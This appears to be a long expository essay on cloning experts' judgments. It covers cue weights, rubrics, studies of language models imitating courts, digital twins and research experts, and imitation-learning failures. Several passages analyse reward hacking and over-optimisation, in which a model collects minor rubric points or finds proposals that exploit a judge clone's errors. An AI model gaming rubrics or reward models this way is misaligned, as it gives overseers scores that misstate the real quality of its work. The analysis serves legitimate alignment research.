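To predict the officer's next scores, the choice between her stated weights and weights estimated by regression depends mainly on how many of her files are available. Suppose she states weights of 30, 28, 22 and 20 when her true weights are 40, 30, 20 and 10. If her consistency is 0.8 and her cues correlate 0.5, her stated weights will predict new scores better than a regression on fewer than about 100 files. With more files the regression will do better, but only slightly, because scores calculated from her stated weights correlate 0.99 with scores calculated from her true ones. A developer can also start with her stated weights and adjust them using the files.

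But the officer may want a clone that judges as she thinks she should. Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to report the weights they had used in their choices, not how important they now thought each feature was. The officer could truthfully give letters a weight of 10 in answer to one question and 25 in answer to the other. The difference would show that she doesn't meet her own standard, not that she doesn't know her policy.

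The main argument for stated weights, from John and Edwards, is that people are bad at combining many pieces of information but can answer simpler questions about one cue at a time. They add that nobody would need a model if overall judgments were fully trustworthy. Stated weights also let the judge leave out influences she rejects. Suppose the officer's scores penalize applicants from rural colleges, but she says a college's rural location should count for nothing. A clone fitted to her scores would apply the penalty to every applicant from a rural college, while one built from her stated weights would not.

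The argument for revealed weights is that the weights people state may be an ideal, a guess or an explanation made up afterwards. The officer may repeat her department's guideline that letters matter, though she barely reads them. Her scores may also reflect knowledge she has never put into words. She might have noticed over the years that some rural colleges grade generously, and adjusted for it without forming a rule.

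The rural penalty could reflect prejudice, knowledge, or a cue missing from the equation, and the scores alone don't show which. For example, if rural applicants tend to have less research experience and the equation leaves it out, the regression will assign some of its effect to the college. Adding research experience to the equation would test this. If the university has records of how its students turned out, it can also check whether rural students did worse than their other cues predicted. If they didn't, the penalty is a mistake by the officer's own standard, since she is trying to predict how students will turn out.

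Where there is no such record, someone has to ask her. Showing her a list of weights works poorly because she would have to judge abstract numbers. It is better to show her applicants who score differently under the two sets of weights, such as one with weak test scores and excellent letters, and ask which score she would stand by. Her explanation may be unreliable, since Slovic's Broker A could give a convincing reason for almost anything in his ratings. If she disowns the rural penalty and it then disappears from her scores on new files, that is much stronger evidence than her explanation that the penalty was a habit she did not want to keep.

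### Rubrics and overall grades

Experts also state weights when they write rubrics for grading a language model's answers. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives points for each item. If the same expert also grades each answer overall, regressing those grades on the rubric items will estimate her revealed weights, as in the older studies.

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a question about severe chest pain. She gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of ten smaller things, such as using plain language and asking about medication. An answer that does all the smaller things but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 20 points. An answer that only says to call an ambulance gets 10, though the doctor would surely grade it higher than the first. This is the classic error of overstating minor cues, and a model trained to maximise the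 rubric's total could learn to collect the small points. The early studies didn't involve AI answers, so they only give developers a reason to look for this problem. Here, the doctor's overall grades would reveal the problem, and she could correct the order by giving the ambulance more than 20 points.

The doctor's overall grades can also be wrong. If she reads quickly, she may give a high grade to a fluent, confident answer that recommends a dangerous dose. A rubric with an item for the correct dose would make her check the dose. In this case the developer should follow the rubric, and she would probably agree once someone pointed out the error.

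## How faithfully do language models copy a particular judge?

If a language model replaces the admissions officer's equation, her university can still check whether the model's scores match hers, but it no longer has a short list of weights to inspect. It can estimate the model's weights by policy capturing, with the model as the judge, and compare them with the officer's. The two checks can give different results, because a model could reach most of her verdicts while relying on different cues.

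### A court's weights and ten models' weights

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) made this comparison with an institution instead of a single judge. They took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. The language model GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models then read a structured profile of each case and gave their own verdicts. Using the same cues each time, Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's. A logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer.

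They compared the weights by *cosine similarity*. To calculate it, we multiply each weight in one list by the matching weight in the other, add the products, and divide the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For the two admissions officers with reversed priorities, it is only 0.67, although their scores correlated 0.92. Comparing weights can therefore reveal a difference that comparing verdicts would miss.

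Left to themselves, the ten models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Neither a model's price nor its results on general benchmarks predicted where it would fall, and GPT-5.4-mini was slightly closer to the court than the larger GPT-5.4. In a second condition, Weller and Barkett told each model which cues had been strong, moderate or weak indicators of the court's past decisions. For five of the models, the similarities were:

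| Model | No guidance | Told the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |

Only the gains in the last three rows were statistically significant. The list gave little new information to models that already weighted the cues as the court did. In a third condition, each model received a comparison of its weights with the court's and had to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 even more than the list did, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

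Across the ten models and three conditions, similarity to the court's weights correlated 0.85 with accuracy, which here means agreement with the court's verdicts. This is partly expected, because the court's weights predict its verdicts and a model that shares them will tend to reach the same ones. But the weights cover only part of what the court does. Given one case with a violation and one without, the court's own regression scores the violation higher only 71 percent of the time. The rest of the court's reasoning might involve combinations of cues, or facts that nobody coded, and a model with a similarity of 0.84 could miss all of it.

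### Loan decisions or loan repayments?

Weller and Barkett's second dataset describes 1,000 German bank customers by 20 cues, such as the size and length of the loan, and labels each customer a good or bad credit risk. The results were much worse than on the first dataset. Five models had similarities between −0.25 and 0.06 without guidance. On a balanced set of 600 customers, they were right 44 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for a regression on the labels.

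Models with similar accuracy made very different decisions. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of the customers and was right 52.5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent and was right 48.3 percent of the time. On a balanced set, a model that rejects nearly everyone will be right about half the time. Each model was consistent, since a weighted sum of the cues predicted its decisions very well.

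Telling the models the weights from the regression on the labels helped only a little, and no similarity rose above 0.21. Weller and Barkett found that the models, on average, then gave more weight to the customer's checking account and the length and size of the loan, but not to two cues that anti-discrimination law now protects. The weight on being a foreign worker fell for four of the five models, in one case from 0.15 to 0.03, and the weight on marital status and sex hardly changed. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models have learned not to base credit decisions on such facts, and so tend not to adopt a historical policy that used them.

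That explanation assumes that the labels record credit officers' decisions. Weller and Barkett cite the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, whose description leaves this open because it refers only to "good or bad credit risks". The repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), defines the label as whether the customer complied with the credit contract, so the label records how the loan turned out rather than anyone's judgment. The data cover only loans granted between 1973 and 1975, so they contain no refusals from which to infer a lending policy.

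These labels record which customers repaid, so a regression on them is what Dawes called an actuarial model. It can't show whether the bank's officers held a customer's sex or nationality against them. The 70 percent figure isn't the bank's approval rate, because whoever assembled the data deliberately included far more bad loans than a normal sample. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it was approving too few customers compared with that figure, its approval rate rose from 37.5 to 99.5 percent.

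The Statlog version also has "severe errors in the coding information", according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Wrong labels don't affect a regression as long as each code always marks the same kind of customer, but a language model uses the meaning of the label. If the prompts repeated the errors, a model that judges credit sensibly could do worse than chance, and GPT-5.4-nano's 44 percent on 600 cases is too low to be bad luck. The cue for marital status and sex also gives single men the same code as women who are not single, so that code doesn't reveal a customer's sex.

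The models did fail to pick up the protected cues, but the cause is unclear. In the regression on the labels, these cues had weights of 0.16 and 0.13, about the same as housing, property and length of employment. A fair test of resistance would check whether the models also ignored those three ordinary cues. Weller and Barkett leave this question to future work, and accept that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. They also found that Claude rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although the cue's fitted weight was small, so a model's stated weights need checking as much as a person's.

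Only the court data test whether a language model can copy a policy. The results are fairly encouraging, but the court is famous and its judgments, unlike an admissions officer's past scores, are public and may well have been in the models' training data.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, usually because its prompt contains information about that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared people's answers with those of twins built from the same people's earlier survey responses and other personal details. Across 17 decision-making tasks, the tested models' average accuracy was between 68 and 72 percent.

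A model can get many answers right by giving everyone the typical answer, so Zhang and Ma used two kinds of correlation. A *profile* correlation measures whether a twin's answers go up and down across the questions as the person's do. An *item-level* correlation measures whether, on a single question, the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. A model that gave everyone the same typical answers could have high profile correlations, since some questions get high answers from almost everyone, but it would have no item-level correlation.

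The twins' profile correlations were medium to high, but their item-level correlations were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half the tasks, no better than a random baseline. Their answers were also less spread out than people's. The twins roughly matched the population but mostly failed to match individuals. Post-hoc corrections on a separate set of personality questions support this. Adjusting the average answer to each question almost eliminated the difference between the twins' mean trait scores and people's, but hardly improved the item-level correlations.

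In some tasks the twins did not resemble a typical respondent either. One task rewards always choosing the more likely of two outcomes. Only 30 percent of people did so, but every model did. In a vaccination scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse, but only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins built on five of the models did. In such cases the twin seems to give the model's own answer instead of the person's. The newest DeepSeek model in the study did better, reproducing 11 of 16 known biases and similar effects, while the other models reproduced 5 to 7.

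People are inconsistent too, so nobody should expect a twin to match every answer. The ceiling is how well people match their own earlier answers when they answer the same questions again, as Hoffman's judges did when they rated the same cases several days later. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people repeat 80 percent of their answers and that the typical respondent's answer matches theirs 68 percent of the time. A twin with 72 percent accuracy has then covered only a third of the distance from 68 percent to the ceiling, though a developer might advertise it as reaching nine tenths of the ceiling.

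The same reasoning shows that inconsistency can't explain item-level correlations as low as 0.30. If a person's answers vary randomly around a stable tendency, a twin that reproduced that tendency perfectly would have a correlation with those answers equal to the square root of the person's test-retest correlation. With a test-retest correlation of 0.64, the twin could reach 0.80. For 0.30 to be the best possible result, the test-retest correlation would have to be 0.09, so people's first answers would barely predict their second.

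How well a model copies a person depends heavily on what it knows about them. In Zhang and Ma's personality study, twins did best when given everything known about a person, and nearly as well with only the information most relevant to personality. Demographic facts alone were much less useful. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models weaker evidence, a person's Facebook posts, and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts did not reliably help. Predictions were better for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, predictions often stayed near average or were good at only one end of the scale.

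Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could then answer the questionnaire fairly consistently with the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4, at least, had more trouble inferring a person's traits from posts than answering in line with known traits. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might infer more from the same posts, but the posts may contain little about how the person would answer a questionnaire. Similarly, an admissions officer's emails may reveal little about how she weighs grades, and the scores she has given past applicants are better evidence.

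### A model trained on experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes a model trained on past scores. Experts had rated critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy, where nobody can look up the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict those ratings.

The model reads a critique and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Averaging removes the randomness of picking a single digit, much as least squares averages out day-to-day variation in an officer's judgments. The training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so training penalizes small errors less than large ones. This makes sense because the experts are unsure of their own ratings.

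The researchers tested the model on critiques it had not seen, using a weighted measure of how often it ranked two critiques in the wrong order. Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had not trained on the ratings. The model could have learned more from the ratings, but the researchers stopped training early. In one of the five ways they split the data, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 with the standard amount of training and to 0.053 with four times as much.

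Most of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques lower. Among critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless, the model before training gave very high scores to 29 percent of those written by AI and 10 percent of those written by people. After training, it gave such scores to none. The model may have learned to judge arguments, or only to mark down the fluent, confident style of AI writing.

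A regression can't settle this because the cues in the critiques aren't coded. The researchers instead changed the wording of the critiques and kept the argument. If the trained model depended on the original wording, its advantage should have shrunk on the rewritten critiques, but it did not. On Mandarin translations, the trained model at first did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. The researchers trained it for longer in one division, and its error on the translations there nearly halved.

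The rewrites rule out memorised phrasing, but not every kind of superficial cue. Even before training, the model gave rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, so whatever had made it overrate worthless critiques must largely have survived the rewriting. It could have been a confident tone, or the presence of a counterexample, whether or not the counterexample worked. A better test would keep the style the same and break the argument, for instance by replacing a sound counterexample with an irrelevant one. The rewrites also don't show how well the model would rate critiques written to exploit it. The researchers expect such critiques to be a major problem if other models train against its ratings.

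### Agreeing with researchers about research

A generally capable model doesn't necessarily agree with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time. For preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, for which estimated human agreement was 77 percent. The benchmark therefore covers the clearer cases, and experts still disagree on some of them.

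The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing, and with so many models and so few pairs, the best could reach about 60 percent by luck. But luck explains the pattern of Fable 5's errors less well. It agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. These figures imply that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question.

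The likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The scoring instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on this, but Baig and colleagues found that the models did so anyway. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications relied mainly on this cue 42 percent of the time. Justifications can mislead, as Claude's ratings of foreign-worker status did, but an experiment supports these. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The order of the two proposals, which should not matter, also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

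Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The justifications suggest that models often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a shallow kind of policy capturing, and it would fail on a proposal that used a favourite technique badly.

One commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

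Low agreement with experts doesn't mean that a model is bad at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of the experiments they designed. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests cover different skills, designing experiments and judging written proposals, but a laboratory that wants good experiments might reasonably choose a different model from one that wants its senior researcher's opinion.

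### What post-training changes

A language model that relies on the wrong cue may lack the right information, or may have it and not use it. Researchers can only guess which is true of a person, because they see only the person's judgments, but they can examine a language model's internal representations. To distinguish the two cases, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, extended the lens model by splitting the judge's side into two lenses. The first describes how the language model turns the cues in a text into an internal representation, and the second describes how it turns that representation into an answer. Laubrock asked which lens changes in *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant.

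The main task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock compared the model's own answers with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. In six models, the probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the answers often ranked them backwards, treating the human texts as more likely to come from an AI. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity (the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of text, in standard deviations) by 0.34.

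Post-training can also improve a model's answers. When the task was to say whether a statement containing a negation was true, several models gave poor answers before post-training and much better ones after it, even though the probes were almost perfect for every model. In both tasks, the models already had the information, and post-training mostly changed how they used it.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, which is close to what a developer does when cloning a judge. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on students' chat messages. The probes changed little, so the training had mainly changed which internal features the model used to answer, and the feature that identified AI writing in the news indicated the opposite in the chats. A developer who fine-tunes a model on an admissions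 officer's files could cause the same problem without noticing, because any feature that happens to track her decisions in those files will produce the right scores there.

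## What does a clone do with cases unlike those it was fitted to?

Developers usually check a clone on files held back from the same set used to fit it. A good result shows that the clone works within its *training range*, the cue values and combinations of cues in the cases it was fitted to, but may show very little about other cases. A case can be new because a cue has an extreme value, because cues that used to occur together no longer do, or because an important fact isn't among the cues. A clone that acts, instead of only scoring files, can also create situations its expert never faced.

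### A veto that never came up

Suppose a grant reviewer rates each proposal's importance and feasibility from 0 to 4, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score. A zero on either rating is a veto, so a perpetual motion machine scores 0 no matter how useful it would be. But in the old proposals that a researcher uses to build the clone, both ratings are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are unrelated to each other. The best weighted sum is then:

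score = 1.5 × importance + 1.5 × feasibility − 2.25

This equation's scores correlate 0.99 with the reviewer's, and within the training range they are never off by more than 0.25. The perpetual motion machine has an importance of 4 and a feasibility of 0. The reviewer gives it a 0, but the clone gives it 3.75, the same score it gives a proposal with a 2 on both ratings, the best in its training range.

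The gap between the reviewer and the clone is always (importance − 1.5) × (feasibility − 1.5). It is tiny for proposals near the middle of the old set and grows quickly as proposals move away from that set. Adding an importance × feasibility term to the regression would remove the gap, but that term accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the reviewer's scores on the old proposals, so the researcher could easily miss it.

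It would take less work to ask the reviewer whether anything would make her reject a proposal outright, and to send her any proposal with a rating outside the range of 1 to 2. A language model might avoid this mistake because its training text includes the fact that perpetual motion is impossible. But then its answer would come from that text rather than from her judgment, and may differ from hers on less obvious cases.

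### Cues that stop moving together

A clone can also fail when every cue has an ordinary value. The two admissions officers with reversed priorities gave similar scores only because their cues were correlated. Suppose that test scores and grades correlate 0.95 in another officer's old files. Two clones, one using only test scores and the other only grades, will then produce scores that also correlate 0.95 and fit her old scores almost equally well. If coaching later raises many applicants' test scores without affecting their grades, and the correlation between the cues falls to 0.3, the correlation between the clones' scores will fall to 0.3 too. Checking the range of each cue would not reveal the change, because only the combinations are new.

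We can't tell from the officer's old scores how she would treat coached applicants. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes what an expert did when a cue had a certain value from what the expert would do if someone intervened to give it that value. The two can differ because a cue may stand in for something missing from the equation, as with the penalty for rural colleges. High test scores, for example, may stand in for the well-argued essays that used to go with them.

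Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) argue in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that a statistical formula is easy to update when the world changes, though critics often call formulas rigid. They cite Rubin's study of how 82 law schools could best predict students' results from college grades and admission test scores. Pulling each school's weights for these two measures partway towards the average for all schools generally worked better than using either that average or the school's own weights from the previous year. Dawes and his colleagues also suggest marking the cases that came after a suspected change and testing whether the cues have different effects in those cases.

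Rubin could use students' results. To update a clone, a developer would need the officer's scores for some of the new applicants, and would have to suspect a change before asking for them.

### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book contains the standard example of a fact that a formula leaves out. An equation predicts with a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would still rely on the equation.

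A forged transcript might be a broken-leg case for the admissions officer. A regression has no weight for it, and couldn't estimate one from a single forgery in 500 files. A language model that reads the whole file may notice the forgery, but if the officer never dealt with one, the model can't learn from her past decisions how she would respond.

A person could override the clone in unusual cases, but Dawes and colleagues argue that people see far too many exceptions. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Always choosing that player would have produced 14 correct answers, but participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they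 used the rule less often. In a 1968 study by Goldberg, clinicians who received a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis were also less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied such overrides in only a few settings.

Experts with more information than a formula don't necessarily make better exceptions to it either. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania met each prisoner and also knew his record. None of their ratings correlated more than 0.06 with whether he later broke parole or committed a crime, while a formula using three facts from the record reached a correlation of 0.22.

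An expert can be right about every broken leg and still make more mistakes than the formula she overrides. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a formula gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong because of a broken leg, and the expert corrects all 10. She also overrides it in 90 ordinary cases, where the formula would have been right 80 percent of the time and she is right 60 percent of the time. She gains 10 correct answers from the broken legs but loses 18 in the ordinary cases. A real broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because anyone can verify it and it nearly settles the outcome, neither of which is true of a good impression in an interview.

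In one counterexample, a specialist who had examined critically ill patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues answer that developers can add what the doctor noticed to the model, and report that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. This works for facts that recur, but developers can't list in advance every rare fact that might matter. Dawes and colleagues also go too far in claiming that whatever a linear model misses in an expert's judgment is unrelated to accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average correlation of 0.17 between what linear models miss in experts' judgments and what they miss in the outcomes.

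All of this evidence concerns accuracy. If the clone is instead meant to give the verdict the officer would give, her overrides are correct by definition, and the only question is how often she would make them. At Oregon, Dawes found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants the admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly included any below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. There was always someone above the cutoff with a comparable strength. So this committee made fewer exceptions than its members might have expected.

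### Cases that the clone brings about

In *behavioural cloning*, engineers train a system to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. When a clone scores one application, the score doesn't change the next application, but when a clone drives a car, each turn of the wheel affects what it faces next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would have reached. If it always stayed in such situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But its first mistake can put it somewhere the expert never went, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to as many as T mistakes in total, so the expected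 number can be as high as T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and the clone goes wrong at every step after its first mistake, it makes about 5 mistakes on average in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200.

Their remedy, called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), is to let the clone act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. The developers add the answers to the data, train a new clone, and repeat. If ε now stands for the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

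Ross and colleagues trained a clone on a person's laps in a racing game whose track floats in space. The clone kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because a good driver's laps are all alike and contain no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it stopped falling off. In a Mario game, a clone trained without DAgger often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

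*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a learner's total error grows with the square of T even if it can consult the expert. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that ordinary cloning can keep the growth proportional to T under certain conditions. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, a single rule must apply at every step, and training must maximise the probability of the expert's actions, as language model training does. The type of model must also be able to represent the expert's rule exactly, which a weighted sum can't do for the grant reviewer.

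The problem is worse when actions are continuous, like steering angles, than when they are choices from a list, like words. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a clone's error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is simple and the system naturally damps disturbances. In a simulation they designed to be hard, applying no control ended up working better than any of the clones. More complex clones did better than simple ones, particularly those that committed to several actions at a time. Expert demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations also limit the error. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

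Language-model agents face the same difficulty because they work through a task in many steps. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs by imitating a larger one. The small models fixed 22.9 and 23.4 percent of the bugs in a standard test after ordinary imitation, and 27.3 and 29.8 percent after a version of DAgger in which the larger model sometimes took a turn. The researchers also measured how much the smaller of the two students differed from its teacher in situations it had reached by itself (0 means no difference). Under ordinary imitation, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

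What the developer asks the expert also matters. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) used a teacher that was the same model as the student but had extra guidance about the task. In 10 of 12 settings, the best training came from having the teacher choose the next action from scratch in situations the student had reached. Between 83 and 85 percent of the student's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14 to 19 percent of the teacher's, so the student's histories gave the teacher many more chances to demonstrate a repair. Students trained this way were also the best at recovering when restarted from histories that had gone wrong.

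Training worked worst when the student had already begun the action and the teacher had to continue it. For one model, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80 to 56 percent when the teacher had to build on the student's reasoning and half of its command. If people are like these models, a developer should show the expert the situation the clone has reached and ask what she would do, instead of asking her to finish the clone's draft.

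### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver cloned from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. On the road, the light comes on only after the clone itself brakes, so the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard would make the clone a better driver, although it would have less information.

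An admissions office could make the same mistake. If staff write "scholarship office informed" on a file after the officer accepts the applicant, a clone trained on complete old files would learn to accept applicants with this note. It would do extremely well on held-back files, where accepted applicants also have the note, but it would reject nearly every new applicant because their files don't have it yet.

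De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. On the usual test, predicting held-back demonstrations, a clone that received the car's past positions did better than a clone without them. But it drove worse, covering about half the distance and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision figures varied a lot. To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then asked the expert about the situations where its actions differed most depending on the subset used. This took far fewer questions than DAgger.

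Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes most such failures to feedback, in which the clone's actions change its later inputs, and applies the causal explanation only when the expert responds to something hidden from the clone. The problem persists under either explanation. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a cloned drone pilot tended to repeat its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the clone relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has needed its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. One recent fix, in *GABRIL* (2025), uses a record of where the human was looking. This record contains some evidence about how the person decides that may be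 missing from the actions alone.

### Searching for the highest score

Developers often use a clone to pick the best of many candidates, or as a reward model for training another system. Both uses search for outputs that the clone scores highly, and that search can lead to cases outside the clone's training range.

Suppose an AI system writes proposals to get the highest score from the grant reviewer's clone, and more ambitious projects are less feasible, so that the ratings for importance and feasibility always add up to 4. The reviewer would give the highest score, 4, to a proposal rated 2 on both, but the clone gives all these proposals 3.75. If small chance errors in the fitting had made the clone's weights 1.6 for importance and 1.4 for feasibility, the clone would still correlate 0.99 with the reviewer on the old proposals. But the AI system would settle on a proposal with an importance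 of 4 and a feasibility of 0, which the clone would score at 4.15 and the reviewer would veto with a 0.

Searching for the candidate the clone scores highest also exaggerates the clone's errors within the training range, because the winner is often a candidate it overrated. If the clone's errors are random and as large as the real differences between candidates, it will overrate the best of 10 by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best of 1,000 by about 2.3. The expert would still rate these winners above the average candidate by the same amounts, so the search is worth doing. *Over-optimisation* begins when further searching raises the clone's score but lowers the expert's rating.

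One way to limit the damage is to stop at that point and return to the expert. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. In place of a human expert, a stronger Claude model wrote a detailed assessment of each piece and scored it. The clone of this expert was based on the same small model that did the writing.

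Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton measured how much of this improvement a writer could achieve by training against the clone, and how many assessments that saved:

| How the clone learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
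| Expert's feedback added to its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the main prompting method, the expert checked 100 pieces after every 50 steps of training. If the scores had dropped significantly, training stopped, and the researchers used fresh assessments to rewrite the clone's instructions. They found over-optimisation hard to undo. Rewriting the instructions did little after the first round, and for research plans the method did no better than the clone with its original instructions.

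Fine-tuned clones held up much better, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals. The expert's written reasons were essential. A clone that learned only from the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, even though it had as many assessments to learn from as the most successful clone. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement collapsed again as the writer changed. This is strong evidence that a clone's agreement with its expert at the start of training doesn't show how long the clone will remain useful.

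Which pieces went to the expert mattered less. For the prompted clones, picking the pieces on which the clone and the expert disagreed most worked no better than picking at random. Picking by disagreement worked well in de Haan and colleagues, but there the disagreement was between a few rival explanations of the expert's behaviour.

These results come from one or two runs of each method, and the expert was a language model, which can make far more assessments than a person can. Even the fine-tuning setup with the fewest labels started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each round. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take an admissions officer 500 hours. Ye and Benton also chose tasks that the expert could still judge well. If the search produces work that the expert can't evaluate, the new labels may contain the same errors as the clone's scores.

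## Do a person's cue weights express their values?

A clone has to reflect what the expert is trying to achieve if it is to judge a new case as she would, but a fitted weight doesn't show this. The corn judges' weight on ear length could have come from a belief about harvests or from a preference for good-looking ears. A lender's weight on a protected attribute could come from a belief about repayment or from prejudice. Many weights probably mix a belief with a value.

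### Two doctors with the same weight on age

Suppose a doctor ranks patients for a treatment by this rule:

priority = v₁ × expected benefit + v₂ × youth

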